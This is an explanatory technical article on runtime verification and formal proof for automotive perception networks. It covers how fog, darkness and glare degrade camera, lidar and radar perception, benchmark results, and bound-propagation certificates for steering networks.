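# Runtime verification of automotive neural networks under changing light and weather

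## What is runtime verification of a perception network?

Runtime verification means checking a system while it runs to find out whether its behaviour and the conditions it relies on satisfy a stated property. In a car, the system is often a perception network, a neural network that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into objects, lanes, free space or a steering target. A component called a monitor performs the check and raises an alarm when the check fails.

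Carmakers also test these networks before release and can prove some of their properties mathematically. Both are forms of design-time verification, which covers weather and light poorly because a test set holds a finite number of images. A car that stays on the road for ten years will meet fog, low sun, snow and dust that none of those images show. A monitor works on the images the car receives as it drives.

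### One frame, from the lens to the brakes

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample requirement for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h: from 50 metres away, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct position. The car covers those 50 metres in 3.6 seconds. At ten camera frames per second, which *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) uses as a realistic example, the network gets 36 frames, and the car moves about 1.4 metres between frames.

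*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous vehicle into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In the sensing step, light from the pedestrian passes through the air and the lens to an image sensor, which records a grid of pixel values. Software may clean up the image, for example by reducing noise. The network then processes the pixels layer by layer. Each neuron outputs a number for the given image, called its activation, and the last layer outputs boxes, each with a class and a score, such as "pedestrian, 0.93". Post-processing removes duplicates where boxes overlap, and detectors commonly drop boxes whose score is below a threshold. The planner uses the remaining boxes to predict where the pedestrian will go and chooses to stop, and low-level controllers apply the brakes.

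Fog and glare affect the first step of this chain. Fog scatters light on its way to the lens, so the pedestrian's outline loses contrast against the road. Low sun drives part of the image sensor to its maximum value and erases whatever was in that part of the picture. Every later component then works as designed. The network gives the pedestrian a score of 0.3, post-processing discards the box as it discards many spurious ones, the planner receives no report of a pedestrian at the crossing, and the car keeps its speed.

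A perception network that fails in changed light or weather has what engineers call a functional insufficiency, a limit of the system that causes a hazard even though every part is intact. The international standard ISO 21448 covers such hazards. *PCICF* (2025) cites an example from the standard, not involving weather, in which a detector misses a skateboarder who moves faster than the pedestrians in its training data. A camera that stops sending images falls instead under the older standard ISO 26262, which defines a hazard through "malfunctioning behaviour", as Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) note in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*.

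### Three causes of a missed pedestrian

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) treats perception as two steps, in which a sensory channel produces data and an algorithm interprets it. A missed pedestrian may result from an error in either step or from a deteriorated sensor.

The sensor may receive too little information. Distance, darkness, fog and a parked van blocking the view all reduce what reaches the camera, and retraining cannot help the network detect a pedestrian whose light never reached it. The car can drive more slowly, so that it gets closer before it has to decide, or use a sensor that fog affects less.

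Sometimes the image contains enough information, but the network misinterprets it. For example, a person would immediately see a pedestrian that the network misses because its training set included few pedestrians in falling snow, or because it didn't learn enough from those examples. More data or a different model can help. Slowing the vehicle gives it more time to respond but doesn't correct the weakness in the network.

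The third cause is a dirty or ageing lens. Shahbeigi and colleagues start from a list of thirty factors that degrade automotive cameras, including scratches, contaminants, pollutants that get inside the housing, ageing electronics and mountings that vibrate loose. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) points out that a cleaning system can remove dirt, unlike bad weather. Dirt also tends to cover only part of the picture. *SoilingNet* (2019) therefore argues against switching off every algorithm as soon as dirt appears, because perception may still work well in the clean areas.

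It is less clear how much gradual ageing matters. Wan, Keen and colleagues (2025), in *VALISENS*, put automotive cameras through thermal cycling, a standard way to accelerate ageing by repeated heating and cooling, and found no significant gradual loss of sharpness or calibration. They then designed their sensor monitor to detect dirt, ice, fogging and permanent imager faults instead. These were initial tests, and thermal cycling does not reproduce years of grit and car washes, so the result is weak evidence about scratched lenses.

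The three causes may be hard for a monitor to distinguish. Mist in the air and a film of water on the lens can blur a single image in much the same way. The difference is easier to detect over several seconds, because a smear on the lens stays on the same pixels while the road moves past.

### Covariate shift, and how fast it happens

Statisticians call the change that fog makes to a network's inputs covariate shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the idea to Shimodaira (2000). In a covariate shift, the frequency p(x) of each input x changes, but the probability p(y|x) that y is the correct label for x stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. Dark images become common, but the correct label for a pedestrian doesn't change.

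This matters even if nobody changes the network, because its overall miss rate depends on the weather it encounters. Suppose it misses 1% of pedestrians in clear air and 20% in fog (invented figures). If 2% of the pedestrians in the test set stand in fog, the overall miss rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.4%. In a foggy valley where that share is 30%, the same network's miss rate is 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 20% = 6.7%. The test result was correct for the mix of images in the test set, but the mix in the valley is different.

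In this definition, "the correct answer stays the same" is safest to read as a statement about scenes, because it can fail for images. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) warns that p(y|x) may not stay constant when the inputs carry less information. Dense fog reduces information in this way, so an empty road and a road with a distant pedestrian can produce the same grey image. Given that image, the probability that a pedestrian is present depends on how many people walk along that road, which varies from place to place.

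Covariate shift is a property of a whole stream of inputs, while an individual input unlike those in the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD). An input can be OOD for reasons other than weather. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish covariate shifts from semantic shifts, in which the content itself is new, such as a class of object that the training data lacked. They also stress that a network may handle an OOD image correctly and fail on a familiar one.

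The speed of the change determines how much evidence a monitor can gather. Glare at a tunnel exit might last two seconds, or twenty frames at ten frames per second, so the monitor has to work almost frame by frame. Dusk takes perhaps an hour, or 36,000 frames, so the monitor can compare averages. Changes of season take months, as does the spread of a car model into a region with different roads and weather. No single drive reveals changes this slow, so the manufacturer has to compare records from many drives. A covariate shift that persists or grows after deployment is called drift. A first winter in a snowy country is a better example of drift than nightfall, which is reversed by morning.

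### Runtime verification in the classical sense

Runtime verification was in use before it was applied to neural networks. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as the study of techniques that check whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. The system produces a trace, which is a sequence of states or events. The property, φ, defines a set of valid traces, and a monitor checks whether the trace so far, w, belongs to that set. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues) gives the example of a traffic light and the property that yellow never comes immediately after red. The monitor reads the colours as they appear, and the sequence "red, yellow" is a violation.

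Leucker and Schallhart argue for three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. If the property is that a moving car never comes within one metre of another object, the verdict becomes false as soon as the car comes that close, and later events cannot change it. Until then the verdict is inconclusive, however long the car has driven without incident, because a violation may still occur. A monitor for a "never" property can therefore detect a violation but cannot certify a car as safe.

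Model checking, a design-time method, examines all possible runs of a mathematical model of the system, which often involves an enormous number of states. A runtime monitor examines one run of the real system, so it needs no model and far less computation, but it detects a violation only when the violation happens. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) concludes that runtime verification is unsuitable for critical properties that a system must never violate, even if the violation is detected.

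The two approaches complement each other best when a proof rests on assumptions. Leucker and Schallhart observe that proofs often need assumptions about the environment, and that these should be checked at runtime. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) build on this idea by having engineers search at design time for assumptions about the environment that are enough to guarantee the property and that the car can check efficiently as it drives. A violated assumption can then give warning before the property itself fails.

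### Why perception strains the classical method

A classical monitor needs access to the facts it checks. For example, it can read a motor's speed from a sensor and compare it with a limit. A perception monitor would need to know whether a pedestrian is there, but the car's only source for that is perception itself. Cheng and colleagues list the errors that matter as missed objects, ghost objects, wrong classes and wrong sizes. A monitor cannot detect these directly because the ground truth (the true state of the scene) is unavailable while the car drives. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that anyone who could work out the number and location of pedestrians from an image without mistakes would already have solved the original perception problem.

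The other difficulty is specifying the property to check. Salay and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, suggest that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable", since people learn such categories partly from examples. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that defining a pedestrian by legs, a torso, arms and a head would require defining each of those terms in pixels too. The problem remains with newer networks, and *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still calls formal specification over learned representations an open challenge.

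Seshia and colleagues propose avoiding the definition by specifying the behaviour of the whole car, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from any object. Such a specification is much easier to write but helps less with checking. If the distance monitor takes its list of objects from the same camera network, it also misses any pedestrian the network misses. The monitor can catch such a miss only if an independent sensor supplies the distances.

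Partial properties can still be checked. Salay and colleagues mention that a rule such as "a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall" can filter out some false detections. Cheng and colleagues sort the available checks by their source of evidence: a second sensor, knowledge of physics or geometry, consistency from frame to frame, or the network's own activations. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) take a largely classical approach with *PerceMon*, a tool that checks the outputs of object detectors and trackers against formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time.

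Much of the literature uses the term more loosely. Bartocci and colleagues acknowledge that researchers in their field do not agree on the difference between "runtime verification" and "runtime monitoring". *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) applies "runtime verification" to monitors that track surrogates, which are measurable quantities that stand in for correctness, such as an input's distance from the training data. Such a monitor does check a stated property ("this image resembles the training set"), but the property concerns an assumption behind the network's answer, and the answer may be right or wrong whether or not the property holds.

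A monitor therefore needs its own metrics. Recall is the share of real failures for which it raises an alarm, precision is the share of alarms that correspond to a real failure, and the false-alarm rate is the share of failure-free inputs that trigger an alarm. For example, if 50 of 1,000 frames contain failures and a monitor raises 100 alarms, 40 of them on failures, its recall is 80% and its precision is 40%. Its false-alarm rate is only 60 out of 950, or about 6%, even though most of its alarms are false.

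### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the declared set of roads, speeds, light and weather for which the maker designed a driving function. One function's ODD might be motorways in daylight without heavy rain. The maker's safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. It applies to the conditions in the ODD, and Hodge and colleagues note that its guarantees cannot be assumed to hold outside them.

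The operational design domain (ODD) and the training data rarely match. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. Chinese signs are outside its ODD, while rare European signs are inside it but may appear in too few training images for the network to have learned them. The same can happen with fog, when the ODD includes it but the training set has very few foggy images. A monitor that checks only the ODD would not flag the rare sign or the fog.

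Even the boundary of the ODD can be vague. A car can compare its speed and position with declared limits, but a limit such as "no dense fog" doesn't specify how dense is too dense, or for which camera. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often formalise only part of the ODD and leave the rest implicit in the data they collected.

### Who takes over

The consequences of an alarm depend on who the fallback is. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation everywhere). CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) stresses that Levels 0 to 2 are not autonomous. At these levels, driver assistance may steer and brake, but a person must watch the road throughout and correct its mistakes. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is active, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy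 and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

At Level 3, a person need not watch the road but must be ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, a vehicle that cannot continue safely must reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state, without help from anyone inside. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) places Waymo's cars at this level.

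With driver assistance, the driver is supposed to catch failures that the monitor misses, but may not be paying attention. Salay and colleagues warn that drivers grow complacent when they believe the assistance is more capable than it is, and that automation can erode the skills they need to step in. Whether a warning reaches such a driver in time is a central question in the US investigation of Tesla's visibility monitor. An attentive driver can see and judge fog without the monitor's help, but can't see a smear on the camera lens from the driver's seat.

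## How much do fog, darkness and glare degrade perception?

In recent tests on real images, darkness reduced the accuracy of camera networks more than fog, rain or snow did. On two benchmarks, camera-only networks lost between 10 and 21 percentage points at night and at most 5 in fog. Losses were larger than these averages for distant objects and for weather missing from the training data.

### What happens to the light

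Koschmieder's equation is the standard description of fog in an image:

I = J · e^(−βd) + A · (1 − e^(−βd))

In fog, a camera records the brightness I = J·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd)), where J is the brightness the object would have in clear air, d is its distance in metres, A is the brightness of the fog, and β is a coefficient that grows with the fog's density. The first term is the object's own light, which weakens with distance. The second is daylight that droplets scatter into the lens. Together they multiply the contrast between a dark coat and the road behind it by e^(−βd). At β = 0.02, 37% of the contrast remains at 50 metres and 14% at 100 metres. Software can increase the contrast again, but doing so also amplifies the noise.

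Darkness degrades camera images mainly by making them noisier. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects N photons on average, its count varies by about √N and its signal-to-noise ratio is also about √N. The ratio is 100 for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons but only 10 for one that collects 100, and noise from the sensor's electronics lowers it further. Street lamps and headlights also light the scene unevenly.

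Later processing cannot recover detail from pixels that glare has saturated. The camera can shorten its exposure to limit saturation, but the rest of the scene then becomes as noisy as it would be at dusk.

Lidar emits its own light, so darkness doesn't degrade it, but fog, rain and snow do. Droplets and flakes reflect some of each pulse back as false points and weaken the rest in both directions. *DGFusion* (Brödermann, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes lidar in fog or snowfall as accurate for nearby objects, with accuracy falling quickly at longer range.

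Radar works in darkness and glare. Its waves also pass through fog almost unhindered because they are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet. Heavy rain weakens radar somewhat. Radar also captures limited detail and, according to *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026), still struggles with small or distant objects.

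*Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) compares camera and radar using the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections into a number from 0 to 1. The camera system scored 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, while both radar systems stayed above 0.44 in every condition. The training data contained no fog or light snow, so the camera system's low scores reflect unfamiliar images as well as lost light.

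### Five detectors and a stop sign

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, tested whether object detectors spot a stop sign early enough for a car to stop (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026). They drove a simulated car towards the sign at 30 mph (48 km/h) and ran five detectors on its camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR. All five were trained on a general photo collection rather than driving data.

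The distance the car needs is its reaction distance plus its braking distance:

stopping distance = s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. With a one-second reaction time and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), the result is 13.4 + 12.4, or about 26 metres. The study used 25.55. At each distance it averaged the five detectors' confidence that a stop sign was present, counting any confidence below 0.20 as zero. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres and then stay at or above that level, because the planner might release the brakes if the sign was no longer detected.

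The first 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction (3⁵ × 4). Another 1,056 went to greater extremes and added more obstructions and altered signs. Fog density and sun height mattered most. In the reported results, YOLOv8's confidence varied most when the thickest fog coincided with a sun 10° below the horizon, so "low sun" in this finding means darkness more than glare.

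For a sign with altered colour and texture, average confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.40 in clear air under a high sun and 0.02 in dense fog with the sun at 10°. Confidence was also about 0.40 in a run that the study describes as severe glare, but the simulator's sun was below the horizon, so the run is poor evidence about glare.

Obstruction caused much of the degradation. With a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign in clear daylight, the detectors reached 0.75 confidence only within 13.55 metres. Adding fog, rain, cloud and darkness shortened that distance by only about two metres. All eight simulated failures that the study describes in detail involve an obstructed or altered sign, so they provide little evidence about weather alone. YOLOv8's averaged results are better evidence, because its confidence fell as fog thickened even when nothing blocked the sign.

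The test was also lenient in rain because it used the dry-road distance for all conditions, although the study's formula gives 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). A detector could therefore pass the test in rain and still detect the sign too late.

The researchers then did two runs in a real car, which tested obstruction by a person, not weather. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was inside its 19-metre stopping distance. The detectors agreed almost perfectly while they were missing it, which is a problem for any monitor that relies on disagreement between networks.

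### Scores on real images

The Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC) contains 4,006 real images, split about equally between fog, night, rain and snow, plus a photograph of each scene in normal conditions. The main task is to assign a class to every pixel. The usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) reports mIoU separately for clear and bad weather.

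MUSES is a set of 2,500 real scenes captured with a camera, lidar, radar and an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel. Brödermann and colleagues score networks on it by panoptic quality (PQ), which also penalises a network for missing or merging individual objects. The two measures in the table are not comparable, so it is best read along the rows.

| Test | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Source |
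|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, camera, clear-weather fine-tuning (mIoU, %) | 78.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 | Shapiro and colleagues |
| ACDC, camera, all-weather fine-tuning (mIoU, %) | 78.8 | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 | Shapiro and colleagues |
| MUSES, camera only (PQ, %) | 58.3 | 53.7 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 47.8 | Brödermann and colleagues |
| MUSES, all four sensors (PQ, %) | 62.2 | 58.9 | 61.3 | 59.8 | 59.0 | Brödermann and colleagues |

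On ACDC the network scored higher in fog than in clear air. Fog doesn't help a camera, so the foggy streets probably contain easier objects than the streets in the clear set, which come from all four groups. Shapiro and colleagues note similarly odd fog scores in their object-detection results. Differences in location can therefore mask the effect of weather in a benchmark average.

Extra sensors helped most in the dark. On the MUSES dataset, the camera-only network scored 57.6 by day and 47.8 by night, and using all four sensors reduced that gap from almost 10 points to 2. The gap between clear weather and fog narrowed only from 4.7 points to 3.3. Most of the overall gain came from lidar: the camera alone scored 55.2, camera and lidar together scored 60.2, and all four sensors scored 61.0. The four-sensor network processed fewer than seven frames per second on a workstation graphics card,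 which is too slow for a camera that delivers ten.

More recent work has concentrated on networks small enough for a car's computer. *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) describes one that scored 75.1 on ACDC's official test. It scored 74.0 in fog, 78.6 in rain, 77.2 in snow and 64.6 at night, which is still the weak point. (The overall score pools the images, so it isn't the mean of the four.) The best results that Shapiro and colleagues list for 2025 are just under 79. Neither ACDC nor MUSES has a category for glare, so there is no comparable figure.

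### Does simulated weather predict real weather?

Simulation can show exactly the same street scene in many kinds of weather, which filming cannot. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) turns each clear scene into 102 altered versions with up to three effects at once, such as fog, low light and rain. A network's score on such images may not match its performance on real roads.

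Scores on synthetic fog can greatly understate how much real fog degrades perception. Foggy Cityscapes adds computer-generated fog to clear street images, at densities up to β = 0.02. One of Leta and colleagues' networks scored 76.7 in clear weather and 74.2 in the densest of this fog, a loss of 2.5 points. On two sets of real foggy images, without any training on real fog, it scored 53.5 and 50.4. Different streets and cameras account for some of that drop, but the comparison can't show how much. Synthetic fog was still useful for training, since the network outperformed every earlier method it was compared with, including several trained on real foggy images.

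Making images look better may not improve detection. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) notes that there is no widely accepted measure of fog realism, and tests human preference separately from detection. In *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated dataset with three fog densities, two standard measures of image quality did not predict how well detectors would perform.

Even matching outputs may not be enough, because a network could rely on different evidence in a real image and its synthetic counterpart. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. They used 96 real road images, ten image generators and three perception tasks (steering angle, drivable area and lane lines), for a total of 2,880 comparisons. For each image, they searched for a small change that would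 shift the network's output by a set amount, and took the pixels that had to change as the evidence behind that output.

In 426 comparisons (14.8%), the synthetic image ranked well on appearance and output but badly on evidence. We would expect 13.5% by chance if the two rankings were unrelated, so a good match in appearance and output barely helped predict whether the network was using the same parts of the scene. To check their method, the researchers trained a steering network to read a small patch that encoded the steering angle, and the method correctly identified the patch.

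The study did not test weather, and its cut-offs are relative, so 14.8% is not an error rate for simulators. A second way of locating the evidence agreed closely with the first for only one of the three tasks. The concern still applies to fog, because a detector might find a pedestrian in simulated fog by a crisp outline that real fog would blur. Simulated weather is useful for finding failures and comparing networks, but a pass in simulated fog is weak evidence of a pass in real fog.

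### Why lost accuracy is not crash risk

An mIoU score gives each class equal weight, so a network could gain several points on buildings and fences without becoming any safer for pedestrians. On ACDC's night validation images, Leta and colleagues' networks scored about 94 for road but only about 39 to 41 for people. In fog, the score for people was about 67.

A car must detect objects from farther away when it is moving faster or the road is wet. In fog with β = 0.02, Koschmieder's equation leaves 60% of an object's contrast at 26 metres, the dry stopping distance at 48 km/h. At 100 km/h, the NIST formula gives a stopping distance of 81 metres, where 20% of the contrast remains. On a wet road at that speed, the car needs 188 metres, where only 2% remains. The network's benchmark score for this fog is the same in all three cases.

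Averages over frames also ignore whether errors cluster. Suppose, for example, that a network misses pedestrians in 20% of frames. If the misses occur at random, a car with 36 frames before a crossing will almost certainly detect the person in time. But if the network misses the same one in five pedestrians in every frame, because they wear dark coats in fog, the car never detects them. False detections can also make the car brake unnecessarily in front of other traffic.

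Shapiro and colleagues cite figures that put 50% of road deaths at night and 14% in rain, and argue that their networks' scores mirror real accident rates. The resemblance is weak evidence because people were driving in most of those crashes, and tiredness, alcohol and speed all contribute to deaths at night. To estimate an automated car's crash risk, its maker would need to know how often the network misses each kind of road user at each distance, for how many frames in a row, and how fast the car drives in such conditions.

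## What can be proved about bad weather before deployment?

Engineers can prove that a small network's output stays within a limit for every image in a set, including images that no camera has recorded. In a 2026 study of simulated steering, such a proof succeeded for five combinations of road, network and bad weather, and the car stayed in its lane in all five. Defining a set of images that matches real weather is the difficult part.

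### Bound propagation with two neurons

Testing runs a network on chosen images and records the outputs. Bound propagation takes a whole set of inputs and computes a range that contains every output the network can produce from them. It needs the network's trained weights, so an outside assessor can use it only if the carmaker shares them.

A tiny network shows how it works. Its input is a single number s, from 0 for clear air to 1 for full fog. Its one layer has two rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common type of neuron that outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The output y is a steering error:

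a = ReLU(s)

b = ReLU(2s − 1)

y = a − b

A tester who tries only clear air and full fog gets y = 0 both times, but y is 0.5 at s = 0.5. Suppose the safe limit is 0.6 and we want to prove that y never exceeds it.

The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. As s goes from 0 to 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y must lie between −1 and 1. That range is correct but too wide to prove anything, because the method allows a = 1 and b = 0 at the same time, which no value of s produces.

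CROWN, a widely used algorithm, also tracks how each neuron depends on s. It encloses the ReLU curve between two straight lines. Here b lies between 0 and s, so y is at least s − s = 0 and at most s − 0 = s. This narrows the range of y to [0, 1], which is still too wide for a limit of 0.6.

Splitting the range of s at 0.5 solves the problem. From 0 to 0.5, neuron b is always off, so y = s. From 0.5 to 1, it is always on, so y = s − (2s − 1) = 1 − s. Neither expression exceeds 0.5 in its half of the range, which proves the limit for every s.

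A real network has thousands of neurons, and some of them switch on or off within even a narrow piece, so the computed range stays somewhat wider than the true one. Because it is never narrower, a successful proof holds for every image in its set. A failed proof may mean either that the network violates the property or that the computed range is too wide to prove it.

### Describing fog as a set of images

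Most research on verifying image networks uses a pixel ball, which is the set of all images whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some amount ε. Pixel balls suit the study of adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes fool a network, but fog makes large changes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it might lift a dark coat from 0.1 to 0.6. A ball that contains this foggy image needs a radius of at least 0.5, so it also contains images in which each pixel's brightness changes independently by up to 0.5, most of which look like static. A network will fail on some of these images even if it can cope with fog.

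In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured the mismatch between pixel balls and haze on small networks that read German speed-limit signs. In six example images, a pixel ball of radius 0.002 to 0.010 was enough to include a misread sign. The largest of those radii is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The networks misread the same signs only once uniform haze made up 22% to 83% of the image. Comparing networks by pixel ball was also misleading for one sign, where the network with the smaller ball (0.002 against 0.006) withstood more haze (62% against 53%).

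Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, let the weather vary along a single line instead. They take two images from the same camera position, one in clear conditions and one in bad weather, and blend them:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_cond − x_clear), with s from 0 to 1

At s = 0.3, every pixel has moved 30% of the way from its clear value to its bad-weather value. The paper's smallest networks take an image of 84 × 28 pixels in three colours, or 7,056 numbers. A pixel ball lets all these numbers vary independently, whereas the blend varies only s. The blend therefore keeps static out of the set and makes it practical to divide the range of s into narrow pieces.

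The two images must differ only in the weather, so the researchers used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The ACDC dataset also pairs real photographs taken in clear and bad weather, but the two photographs in a pair come from separate drives, so the viewpoint and the scene change too.

The researchers first tried to compute the fog with Koschmieder's equation. In the road area, the computed fog matched CARLA's fog with an R² of 0.848, accounting for about 85% of the variation. But the steering network reacted far more strongly to the computed fog than to the simulator's, so they abandoned the formula. Formulas for night failed in the same way. One likely reason is that R² gives every pixel in the area equal weight, while a steering network may depend on the few that show lane markings, so a small mismatch in those pixels could matter more than a good match everywhere else.

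### A steering network on two simulated roads

The networks in the study turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. They steered a simulated Tesla Model 3 at a constant 20 mph (32 km/h) on a highway loop, driven in both directions, and on a 2.3 km lap of an urban arterial road with tighter corners. The results exclude the arterial's two intersections, where a conventional controller drove the car.

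For each road, the researchers trained one network on clear images only (the "clear-trained" network) and another on clear, fog, night and low-sun images (the "mixed-trained" network). "Low sun" means darkness more than glare, because the surrounding terrain puts the whole road in shadow. For the highway, the clear-trained network has 5,152 ReLUs and the mixed-trained network has 15,456. For the arterial road, they have 50,944 and 101,888. To get good driving from such small networks, the researchers first trained a larger one and used it as a teacher.

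A proof also needs a limit on the steering error. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so a centred car has (3.5 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 m to spare on each side. A constant steering error makes the car turn steadily, and its sideways offset grows with the square of time:

offset = v² · T² · Δδ / (2L)

Here v is the speed (8.94 m/s), T is how long the error lasts, Δδ is the steering error in radians and L is the wheelbase (3.005 m). With an offset of 0.668 m and T = 1.85 seconds, the tolerance is 0.0147 radians (about 0.84 degrees), which is 1.2% of the network's maximum steering angle of 70 degrees.

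The researchers then applied CROWN at camera positions about 14 m apart, 133 of them on the arterial. At each position, they divided the range of s into 16 sub-intervals and bounded how far the weather could shift the steering from its clear-weather value. They averaged these bounds over the lap and compared the result with the tolerance. With only four sub-intervals, the bound for one case was 1.07 times the tolerance, too loose to prove that the average shift stayed within it.

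Each position can have its own value of s. The verifier can treat each position separately because the worst possible average is the average of the worst shifts at each position. It therefore doesn't have to try the 10¹³³ combinations that ten strengths at each of 133 positions would give. It has 133 × 16 = 2,128 pieces to bound, which takes a few minutes on one graphics card.

The table compares the proofs with laps in the simulator, three for each case. Each distance is the furthest the car strayed from the lane centre. Clear conditions have no meaningful proof because every shift is measured relative to them.

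| Road and network | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | 0.28 m | 0.40 m, certified | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Highway, mixed-trained | 0.12 m | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| Arterial, clear-trained | 0.42 m | left lane, refused | left lane, refused | left lane, refused |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | 0.40 m | 0.59 m, refused | 0.30 m, refused | 0.67 m, certified |

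"Certified" means only that the bound stayed within the tolerance, not that the car is approved for the road. The car stayed in its lane in all five certified cases and left it in five of the seven refused cases. On the highway, the proof results matched the lap results in every case.

### Failures between the tested strengths

At full strength, the clear-trained arterial network's average steering shift was 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so a proof at full strength alone would have certified the network for both conditions. But like the two-neuron network, it reacted most strongly at intermediate strengths, where its shift reached 1.01 times the tolerance in fog (at s = 0.41) and 1.87 times in low sun (at s = 0.60).

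Ghalan and colleagues use these peaks to explain why the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. The peaks don't fully explain this, because the car drove those laps with the conditions at full strength, where the average shift was within the tolerance. It seems more likely that averaging hid a real failure at full strength, and that the search over s gave the right verdict even though the peaks didn't cause the failures on the track. The researchers leave driving tests at intermediate strengths to future work, so the failures at s = 0.41 and 0.60 remain predictions.

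Paterson and colleagues give a cleaner example, from a network that classifies general photographs. Their tests indicated that the network first misclassified one image of a truck at a haze level of 0.365. Using Marabou, a constraint solver that considers every haze level up to a limit, they found that the network already mistook the truck for a car at 0.0723, then classified it correctly again by 0.18. The tests missed the earlier failure because they searched by repeatedly halving the range, which works only if a network that has failed keeps failing as the haze thickens. Such cases may be uncommon, since testing and proof gave identical limits for all 30 traffic-sign images they checked.

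The two refused cases in which the car drove cleanly, the mixed-trained arterial network in fog and at night, have a different explanation. In both, no single strength pushed the average shift beyond the tolerance. But when the researchers chose a strength for each position so that every shift pointed the same way, the average shift reached 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. These shifts come from the network's actual outputs, so even a perfectly tight bound could not have certified either case.

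CARLA's fog is equally dense along the whole road, so no lap could have contained such a sequence. Real fog is often patchy and street lamps light a road unevenly, so it is reasonable to expect a network to handle changing strength. But real fog patches are extremely unlikely to push the steering the same way for two kilometres, so the refusals are weak evidence that the car would leave its lane in practice.

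### How far to trust the certificates

A blend of clear air and dense fog shows distant objects more clearly than real thin fog would. If the dense fog has a density coefficient of β = 0.02 in Koschmieder's equation, a half-strength blend keeps 57% of an object's contrast at 100 m, while real fog of half the density keeps only 37%. At 20 m the two nearly agree, at 84% and 82%. The difference may not matter much for steering at 20 mph, but it would matter for detecting a pedestrian 80 m away. A half-strength night blend is also odd, because CARLA switches on the headlights when the sun is below the horizon, so the blend combines half-bright headlights with half of the daylight.

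Averaging over the lap is probably the weakest part of the argument. The tolerance describes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, or 16.5 m of road, but Ghalan and colleagues compare it with the average error over a whole lap. They chose the average because judging each network by its worst single frame rejected networks that drove cleanly. However, an error of three times the tolerance at ten positions in a row, more than enough to take the car out of its lane, would add 3 × 10/133 = 0.23 of the tolerance to that average. Errors to the left also cancel errors to the right. An average over about two seconds would fit the derivation better, although it would require positions much less than 14 m apart.

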